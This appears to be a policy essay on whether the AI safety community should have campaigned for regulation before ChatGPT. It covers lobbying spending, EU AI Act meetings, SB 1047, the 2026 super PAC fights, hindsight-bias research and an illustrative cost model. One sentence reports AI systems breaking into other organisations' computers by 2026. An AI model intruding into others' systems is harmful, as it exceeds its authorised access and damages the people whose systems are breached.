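The table gives two figures where published totals disagree. The lower figure for Anthropic in 2023 comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and the lower figure for Nvidia in 2025 comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic add the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) to the third-quarter filings in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia calculates its spending under a different rule from the other two, so comparisons between companies are rough.

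These sums are still small compared with what older technology companies spend. Meta spent $24.2 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

### Industries nobody had warned about

Many of the new lobbyists had no reason to care about AI safety rules, because no safety campaign was asking for limits on hospitals, banks or the electricity supply of data centres. From 2023 to 2024, the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose by 44 per cent overall, but by 64 per cent in health care and 96 per cent in finance, insurance and property. The number of lobbyists working on data centres grew from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025.

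Copyright is a useful comparison because the people who organised wanted stricter rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a society of composers and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both groups wanted to stop AI companies from training models on songs without permission. They had money at stake and the government was about to make decisions, which was enough to start them lobbying without any talk of extinction.

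Lobbying on privacy shows much the same pattern over a longer period. In 2024, technology companies spent heavily on lobbying over privacy, children's online safety, patents and broadband, for reasons unrelated to AI safety advocacy.

Lobbyists mostly describe the growth as a response to ChatGPT and to the value of government decisions. Joel Richard, who chairs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks", and that every sector wanted an advantage in the market or a government contract. Tony Samp, who lobbies for OpenAI, called the government a "gigantic potential customer". Lobbyists have an interest in telling companies that Washington matters, but Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, similarly said in July 2026 that the companies were lobbying as much for government support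 as against regulation.

Anthropic's recent filings also show how little of this spending concerns safety bills. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company in June 2026, and that it had to take models offline while it negotiated. That quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, military procurement and AI in health care, as well as on safety standards. Infobae lists child safety and data centres' electricity costs among the company's lobbying subjects in the next quarter.

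The growth in lobbying therefore fits the view that money made it inevitable. Safety advocates may have added to it, but companies would have hired most of these lobbyists anyway.

### What set off the lobbying in Brussels

The European record is more detailed and allows a better test of timing. Segerie's figure that industry had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). *Byte by byte* also counted 277 meetings between lobbyists and members of the European Parliament, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022.

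Meetings in the Parliament peaked in March 2023, at 67. That month the two members leading work on the AI Act proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, which would have placed demanding duties on their developers. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four meetings. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, just after the Parliament had agreed its position. The companies responded to proposals for binding rules.

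The pause letter came out only on 22 March, so it can't explain most of that month's meetings. OpenAI was already asking the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself before ChatGPT's release, and European software associations had objected to rules on general-purpose AI in September 2022. Public warnings about extinction seem to have mattered less to these companies than the text of a law. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its figures depend on what officials chose to disclose, but the timing of the peaks is hard to explain by anything other than the legislation.

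This supports Green-Lowe's argument that a serious bill creates its own opponents. It also means the community could have warned the public for years without provoking much lobbying, as long as nobody turned the warnings into a bill.

### Investors and SB 1047

In the United States, some of the loudest opposition came from investors. According to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, registered to lobby for the first time in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000, partly on AI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen was already a vocal opponent of AI regulation. In 2025 the firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million for AI-related work, more than triple the 2024 amount.

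The firm's lobbying registration is better evidence of provocation than the overall growth in lobbying, because it came within six months of the pause letter and the firm's founder had been arguing publicly against the kind of rules that safety advocates wanted. But ChatGPT had also made AI start-ups far more valuable, so an investor in them would have had a financial reason to oppose regulation even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

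The fight over SB 1047 was more directly about safety. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that the bill's defeat left behind a "galvanized opposition". The critics included academics who favoured open-source AI and companies smaller than the leading developers. Most kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and had found arguments that worked.

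The California bill's supporters had also made themselves easier to attack. For example, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and opponents could say the union only wanted to slow a technology that threatened its members' jobs. Leicht thought this case was less clear-cut than others because the bill's supporters came from across the political spectrum.

The case that the surge provoked opposition is strongest in Sacramento, where people organised against a safety bill and some of them stayed organised afterwards. But Leicht's forecast was only partly right. California enacted SB 53 a year after the first bill was vetoed, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The opposition had not become strong enough to stop these laws, although they required less of companies than many advocates wanted.

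### A window too small

Leicht thought the policy window in the first two years after ChatGPT had been too small for what safety advocates attempted. They had raised awareness and held many good conversations, but he doubted that they had made comprehensive safety laws by about 2028 much more likely. In his view, awareness might have grown anyway as AI began to cause moderate harm, whereas the organised opposition was a lasting setback.

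In his view, part of the trouble was that advocates wanted rules for dangers that had not yet appeared. To justify strict rules, they had to describe frightening scenarios. They usually hedged carefully in writing, but officials remembered the scenarios better than the hedges. Some advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid, and they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that existing models posed limited biological risk. Rules against future dangers also create paperwork and delay immediately, while their benefits come later and may never be visible to voters.

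Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on building government institutions. Companies had resisted the new AI safety institutes much less than they resisted binding rules, and the institutes had gained expertise and a good reputation with people on different sides. He would have waited to seek binding rules until the dangers were more concrete, when the institutes' recommendations would carry weight.

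Leicht says his argument depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way. Someone who expects a sudden jump would see 2023 as possibly the only chance to act, and he says that on that view advocates should have pushed harder. The incidents of summer 2026 have given his assumption some support, since they alarmed politicians without causing a catastrophe.

Defenders of restraint can use Leicht's account as evidence that advocacy can backfire. But he was criticising what advocates asked for in 2023 and 2024, and the institutions he preferred resemble the monitoring office that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. If such an office provokes little resistance, advocates could have asked for one years earlier without creating the opposition Leicht describes.

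### One party's executive order

Green-Lowe criticised the same period for a different reason. He thought advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every bill they endorsed, and that they were careless to rely on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order needed no vote in Congress, so no Republican had to agree to it, and the next president could revoke it. Trump did so in January 2025, less than two months after Leicht warned that the order was in danger.

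Green-Lowe also doubted that the order was worth the political damage. Companies had to report the results of certain safety tests to the government, but they could release a model even after reporting that it seemed dangerous. Further laws would still have been necessary, and bypassing Congress made them harder to pass.

A reader replied that the executive order had still been useful because it made safety tests more prominent and brought the regulation of training, not just of finished products, closer to the Overton window. A company that has to report a problem also has a reason to fix it. Many advocates had expected Congress to do nothing for years, so an executive order appealed to those who thought time was short.

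People also disagreed about how lasting the damage was. One reader thought the order had turned Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Others attributed Republican opposition mainly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done, which they thought Republicans might overcome. Green-Lowe had found Republican staff in Congress open to reducing catastrophic risks even in 2025, though they were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. The July 2026 bill on shutting down AI systems, which had sponsors from both parties, suggests he was right about at least some of them.

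In February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit that succeeded the Bletchley meeting, Vice President JD Vance told other governments, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone offers several possible reasons for the change since Bletchley, including new governments, other urgent priorities and stronger competition over AI. None of them requires a backlash against safety advocates. But Vance is unlikely to have singled out safety if advocates had not made it the subject of an earlier summit.

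### Who gets to regulate

With little prospect of a federal law, the conflict moved to the states. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to pass a provision that would have kept states from regulating AI. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim.

Supporters of the attempts in Congress to block state AI laws said that companies needed one national framework instead of many state laws. Critics thought the aim was to have almost no rules, since Congress had passed nothing to replace the laws it would be blocking. The attempts are mixed evidence on whether the 2023 surge provoked opposition. They came after California and New York had taken up safety bills, but they covered state AI laws of many kinds, including Colorado's 2024 law, which was mainly about discrimination by automated systems. Companies also have reasons to prefer one law to 50, whatever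 the subject.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 to elect candidates who agreed. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its main donors included Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

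In a press release, Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" and candidates who would not "play ideological games" with the economy and national security. It cited jobs, growth and American leadership. Green-Lowe thought that most talk of losing to China was "political theater" by companies that wanted to avoid rules, and pointed out that few national security experts were calling for no safety regulation at all. He may be right about some companies, but others may believe the argument even though it suits them.

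The fund's choice of target is better evidence of what provoked it than its press release. It first targeted Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country. One advertisement said groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people connected with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had once supported.

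The people who made that advertisement evidently knew about the AI safety community and thought its reputation would hurt Bores. An industry that was only protecting its profits might have targeted a politician who wanted to tax data centres.

The fund's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, looked much more like ordinary business politics. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that the ad called him a Trump conservative and praised American technology investment but never mentioned AI.

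The fund's methods also came from the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose former staff had worked on the crypto campaigns. Crypto companies had built a large political fund to fight regulation even though nobody was warning that their product might cause human extinction. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, more than either AI network. Its example is probably the best evidence that an industry with this much money would have entered elections even without the 2023 surge.

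### The elections of November 2026

Leading the Future soon had a rival in Public First, which two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. One part of the group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta formed its own fund, partly to oppose state regulation.

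| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Reported spending | at least $54m | more than $63m |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate means less than it seems to, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI. Public First took on harder races, and its winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's law.

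Bores lost his Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million for him, so his defeat doesn't simply show that the side with more money wins. Counter-mobilisation can evidently work in both directions, since the result also mobilised safety advocates. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, an investor who was Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself in October.

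Neither fund did much in the general election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most contests after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of official records by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then the public had turned against the industry. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

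Candidates who take a fund's money may not vote as the fund would like. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wanted federal "guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

The fund may still get much of what it wants, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and the fund's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

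### A divided industry

AI companies were divided in the election. Anthropic funded much of the campaign for stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funded much of the campaign against them, and many OpenAI employees disagreed with him. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action complained in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. His claim may be nearly true of lobbying, but it was wrong about elections, where Public First reported spending more than Leading the Future.

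Leicht noted that some opponents of SB 1047 and similar proposals saw requirements to test models as a way for leading developers to burden their smaller competitors. These opponents would say that Anthropic's support proves their point, since a large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad, and Anthropic could have burdened its competitors for less than the $40 million it gave to a political group.

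OpenAI's position is also more complicated than its president's donations suggest. In the third quarter of 2026 it talked to Congress and several departments about security tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for overseeing safety, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Without that protection, it would risk a lawsuit by discussing dangers with its competitors. But in asking for an oversight framework, OpenAI also hoped to influence what went into it.

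On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal safeguards, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Companies that had funded opposite sides in the elections could all accept outside audits, which Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020, as long as nobody could enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each reported record lobbying spending in the quarter that ended the next day.

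These divisions weaken the simple version of the provocation argument, which holds that safety advocacy united the industry against it. One of the leading developers became the advocates' biggest political donor. The community's long friendship with the companies may have helped win that support, which is a point for the defenders of restraint. The support also leaves the movement dependent on a company it may one day need to oppose.

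### What earlier advocates would have faced

If safety bills provoke opposition, a bill in 2018 would have provoked it then, since the big technology companies already had lobbyists. Starting early would have given advocates little more than a few years' practice, and might have given companies a reason to build a political operation before ChatGPT made them rich. This is the better argument for restraint, and the fights over SB 1047 and Bores lend it some support.

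If the money made opposition inevitable, each year of waiting gave opponents time to grow and gained the community nothing. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had no registered lobbyists, Andreessen Horowitz had not begun to lobby, and Leading the Future did not exist.

The evidence suggests that the AI boom determined how large the opposition became and that safety bills influenced where some of it was directed. If so, an early campaign for binding rules would still have met opponents, but probably fewer and less wealthy ones than in 2025. Companies that later tried to repeal any resulting law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. But advocates would have needed 60 votes to pass it, at a time when few senators had thought about advanced AI and no chatbot had alarmed their voters.

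## What could have been known at the time

In 2018 nobody knew how many lobbyists and political funds would oppose AI safety rules by 2026. How restraint turned out doesn't show whether it was a sensible decision. That depends on what people could have known at the time about the speed of AI progress and the likely public reaction, and on what they could reasonably have done about it.

### The Gurkhas and the surgeon

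Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiment on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted his paper (Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence, different for each group, saying how the war ended, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated from the description how likely each ending had been.

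Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this, using four events. In all of them, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it very relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats, but those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it much less relevant. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

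Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found the effect and two later studies that did not.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, surprised most people in the AI alignment community and arrived during a pandemic that was already taking up much of their attention, according to a commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. Hindsight may be why it looks like a plain warning to people who now know about ChatGPT.

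Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no further information about the decision's quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. The sample was tiny, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the bias again among 692 people. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed it.

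Results can still be fair evidence of a decision's quality when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. As Baron and Hershey point out, it is reasonable to suspect that poor decisions led to a space shuttle accident. Much of the AI safety community's reasoning was private, so its critics can reasonably be somewhat suspicious too. But outcome bias can also favor the defenders of restraint. Britain's funding for AI safety was a good result, but it doesn't show that restraint was a good plan if the funding came mainly because of ChatGPT.

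### A median decades away

Surveys of experts gave the community reason to think it had plenty of time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later criticised the restraint, and her colleagues received 352 responses to a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019).

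In a similar survey in late 2019, researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)). Among those who answered both surveys, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. They expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. An official who asked the experts about human-level AI shortly before GPT-3 would therefore have heard no more urgency than before.

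In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried a different method. She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power it might take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought an AI that sped up AI research would be enough to transform everything else.

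Epoch AI, a research group, compared several of these forecasts, including a 2022 survey by Grace's organisation AI Impacts and the combined predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Forecast | Even chance by | Chance of an earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2050 | about 15% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | about 2040 | about 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 2059 | 12% by 2030 |
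| Metaculus, in Epoch's comparison | 2039 | 29% by 2030 |

The forecasters were not all predicting quite the same thing, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Judging by the middle column, waiting seems to carry little risk. With 30 years left, someone could spend five of them learning and still have most of the time to act. Ord had this kind of schedule in mind when he advised doing specific work late. The last column gives more reason to start early. In 2020, Cotra's figures implied about a one in seven chance that transformative AI would arrive within 16 years. The campaign against autonomous weapons has already spent 13 years in talks without getting a treaty. On that evidence, anyone who hoped for an international agreement on AI needed to begin almost at once to be ready if transformative AI arrived that soon.

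Cotra's model was also very sensitive to its assumptions, and people who remembered only "2050" missed nearly all of that uncertainty. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative estimate for 2036 as 2 per cent and her aggressive estimate as 45 per cent.

A 2017 Finnish foreign ministry paper on existential risks, produced with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, shows what a government might have heard about AI. It said many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence "within the next century". It also cited the survey estimate of an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, but warned that such surveys were unreliable. The paper's account was accurate, but few ministers would have acted urgently on something that might happen within a century.

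All these forecasts concerned what machines would be able to do, not when voters and politicians would start to care. ChatGPT was far from transformative in Cotra's sense, yet it helped bring AI into politics within months. So someone who correctly expected transformative AI in 2050 could still have been badly wrong about how long AI would stay out of politics. A commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* recalled no discussion of a sudden shift in the Overton window.

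### What insiders believed

Some people close to the decisions expected AGI much sooner than survey respondents did. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of letting poor forecasts control funding before ChatGPT. He thought they had put the median date for AGI at least 30 years away and the chance of ruin at 10 per cent or less, and he asked people who knew better to correct him.

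Ord answered with figures from an exercise he had run at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. Eight staff members had drawn curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be only five years away. He said his own timelines had been wrong.

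Someone who privately expected AGI in 2034 can't defend early restraint by pointing out that most experts said 2060. But 17 years may still have seemed long enough to do research first, and the institute was short of staff.

Outsiders would have had trouble learning what these people thought. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This was the argument about harmful publicity again. As a result, a legislator who read only published forecasts got a calmer picture than some of the funder's own advisers had.

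Another commenter said that many at Open Philanthropy expected AGI within 30 years. According to this commenter, most of the funder's AI safety money was meant for cases in which AI came sooner or was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's figures implied, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. If so, the funder was preparing for AI to arrive earlier than the median forecast, though mainly through research.

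It is still too soon to say whose forecast was best. One participant objected that Yudkowsky was calling the forecasts "bad" before AGI had arrived. Another, Matthew Barnett, still expected transformative AI in Cotra's strict sense in about 2045. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, which could prove as wrong for being too early as a median forecast of 2076 could for being too late.

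There was also no reliable way to pick the right forecasters in advance. In 2022, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra's model had predicted in 2020 that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025. A participant who compared the two concluded that the wider world, including superforecasters, had "massively underestimated" AI progress in the 2020s. A funder who chose advisers by their general forecasting record might well have become less worried about AI.

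### No fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, Yudkowsky argued that no event would make alarm about AGI socially acceptable. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, even if they had already smelled smoke. If no such signal was coming for AGI, people who waited for one would act too late.

Read as advice, the essay supports acting early. But it also contains a pessimistic prediction about how people behave, and a community that believed this prediction could easily decide that persuading the public was hopeless.

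Readers argued about that prediction in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One suspected that it was "roughly correct", because people play down each new advance and had not reacted to GPT-3 or to AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The commenter wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima had warned the world about nuclear weapons while very few existed, but that nobody could count on being that lucky again. Another reader doubted that politicians and voters would do nothing while AI took over their way of life, pointing out that governments had regulated nuclear power and human cloning, and had imposed sweeping restrictions within weeks in 2020. This reader expected people to try to regulate AI, though not necessarily well.

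The events of 2023 favoured the second reader. Contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction, worrying about extinction no longer made a person look foolish, even among AI researchers, after the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on it.

It has held up better as a prediction about action. People leave a building when an alarm goes off, but by autumn 2026 governments had still not agreed on any strong limit on AI, even after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

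The Center for AI Safety wrote the extinction statement and collected the signatures. People can therefore deliberately create an alarm of sorts, at least once enough respected scientists are worried. An earlier attempt would have lacked Hinton's signature and probably those of company heads, but the community could have drafted the statement and kept a list of people to ask.

### Outreach before ChatGPT

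Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, prepared for a "huge flood of interest" in AI. He wrote in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* that he could see it coming by 2022. He had long thought that Google would see AI as a threat to its search engine once language models scored well enough on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and he expected that to happen in 2023. At a rich person's party before ChatGPT's release, he also noticed that well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

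He cut back sharply on technical work and began to write for wider audiences. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and used some of the entries in an overview of catastrophic risks. He also started a textbook so people could learn the subject without moving to Berkeley. He finished a paper for lay readers on why natural selection might favour AI over humans, then held it for months until OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought another of his papers had come out about a year too early.

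His account is better evidence of foresight than most recollections, because he changed what he did and the competition took place in 2022. He also acknowledged that his newsletter began only in 2023, so he could claim no foresight for it.

He was much harder to recognize as a good forecaster at the time. Few funders would have moved money out of research because of a test score and a conversation at a party. Other people may have changed careers in 2018 because they expected a surge of interest that never came, and they have little reason to write about it now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. He might be right, but in 2020 his estimate was one of many.

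Hendrycks was not quite alone in preparing. Another commenter in the thread had spent two and a half years organising volunteers to build AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI safety. They thought the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". Its thinkers had little faith in public discussion, and some had discouraged people from trying to reach a wide audience.

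One reader agreed that the community had failed to do things it should have done, but complained of "massive hindsight bias" in the original question. "We ended up in one possible world," the reader wrote, and people might have prepared for many others that never came about. The questioner, who had meant to acknowledge the bias by writing that the answer was obvious in retrospect, agreed completely and added a note to the top of the post. The questioner had also asked for less than some critics do, arguing that tools and plans should have been ready but that campaigning need not have begun before the public was interested.

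### An invented campaign

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people could disagree about campaigning early. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose a campaign has a chance *p* of winning a lasting gain worth *G*, a chance *q* of provoking a backlash that costs *B*, and takes resources worth *c* away from research. Its expected value is:

p × G − q × B − c

With a 10 per cent chance of a gain of 100, a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 30 from backlash, and a research cost of 5, the campaign is slightly worse on average than doing nothing. Modest changes in these estimates would reverse that result.

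| Beliefs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 − 6 − 5 | −1 |
| Success is 15% likely | 15 − 6 − 5 | +4 |
| Backlash is only 10% likely | 10 − 3 − 5 | +2 |
| Success is 15% likely, but a backlash costs 60 | 15 − 12 − 5 | −2 |

In the starting case, the campaign breaks even at an 11 per cent chance of success. Nobody in 2017 could tell a 10 per cent chance from a 15 per cent one, and hindsight can easily produce an error larger than that five-point gap. If knowing about ChatGPT raised a critic's estimate by 10.8 points, the average shift in Fischhoff's experiment, the same campaign would seem to be worth almost +10.

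Waiting can be better than either campaigning immediately or giving up, because people may learn whether a campaign would work. Suppose there is an even chance that politicians are receptive, and that a campaign succeeds 20 per cent of the time if they are and never if they aren't. The average chance of success is still 10 per cent, so campaigning immediately is still worth −1. A group that waits to find out can choose to campaign only if politicians are receptive, in which case the campaign is worth 20 − 6 − 5 = 9. There is a 50 per cent chance of that, so waiting is worth 4.5.

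But opponents may organise in the meantime. The last column assumes that they cut the chance of success by two-fifths.

| Average chance of success at the start | Campaign now | Wait, with no new opponents | Wait while opponents organise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 4 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

Two people whose starting estimates differed by five percentage points could agree about everything else and still be right, given their own estimates, to act differently. The one with the lower estimate should still wait, though waiting is now worth very little, while the one with the higher estimate should have campaigned at once.

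The calculation overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that the group learns the answer before its opponents gain strength. In fact, ChatGPT brought public interest and industry money at about the same time. The group also didn't need to wait to learn something about whether anyone would listen, since polls and short meetings with legislators were fairly cheap.

### A cheap hedge

The community could have prepared quietly, as a middle course between campaigning and doing nothing. A small team could have written briefings for officials, drafted a few modest laws, and trained half a dozen people to speak to journalists and legislators. This would have risked little backlash, because nobody would have been making public demands yet.

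Suppose this preparation takes 1 unit from research, on the same invented scale, or a fifth of what the full campaign takes. If there is an even chance that politicians will become receptive, the preparation breaks even if it raises the chance of success in that case by 2 percentage points, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the chance of their becoming receptive is only 10 per cent, it has to add 10 points. That is a lot to expect from some briefings and six people, but not absurd when the alternative is to start from nothing once politicians become receptive.

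One commenter in the thread doubted that such preparation was worth it. The commenter wrote that nobody could know in advance which policies to ask for or which arguments to answer, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. The commenter also doubted that the community should have turned computer scientists with no gift for public speaking into media planners. Voters had cared far more about the economy and health care for 15 years, and nothing suggested that this would change so suddenly.

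The risk that a plan would become outdated is a reason to keep the preparation small and revise it. Some proposals that existed by 2021, such as a monitoring office and incident reports, would have needed little rewriting. The commenter's worry about staff is more serious, because the field was tiny and the Center for AI Policy later showed how badly a new advocacy group can hire. But the work did not have to take researchers away from their projects. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so there was probably money for a few press officers and legislative drafters. An experienced drafter could have learned enough about AI from a researcher in a few weeks.

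Preparation was harder to justify for anyone who thought the public was extremely unlikely to take an interest before AGI arrived, or that politicians could do nothing useful even if it did. Shah, the DeepMind researcher who had expected the subject to go mainstream and later wished large demands had been ready, seems to have held neither view. For people with his beliefs, the arguments for and against a public campaign before 2023 were closely balanced, but a few drafts and trained speakers were worth paying for.
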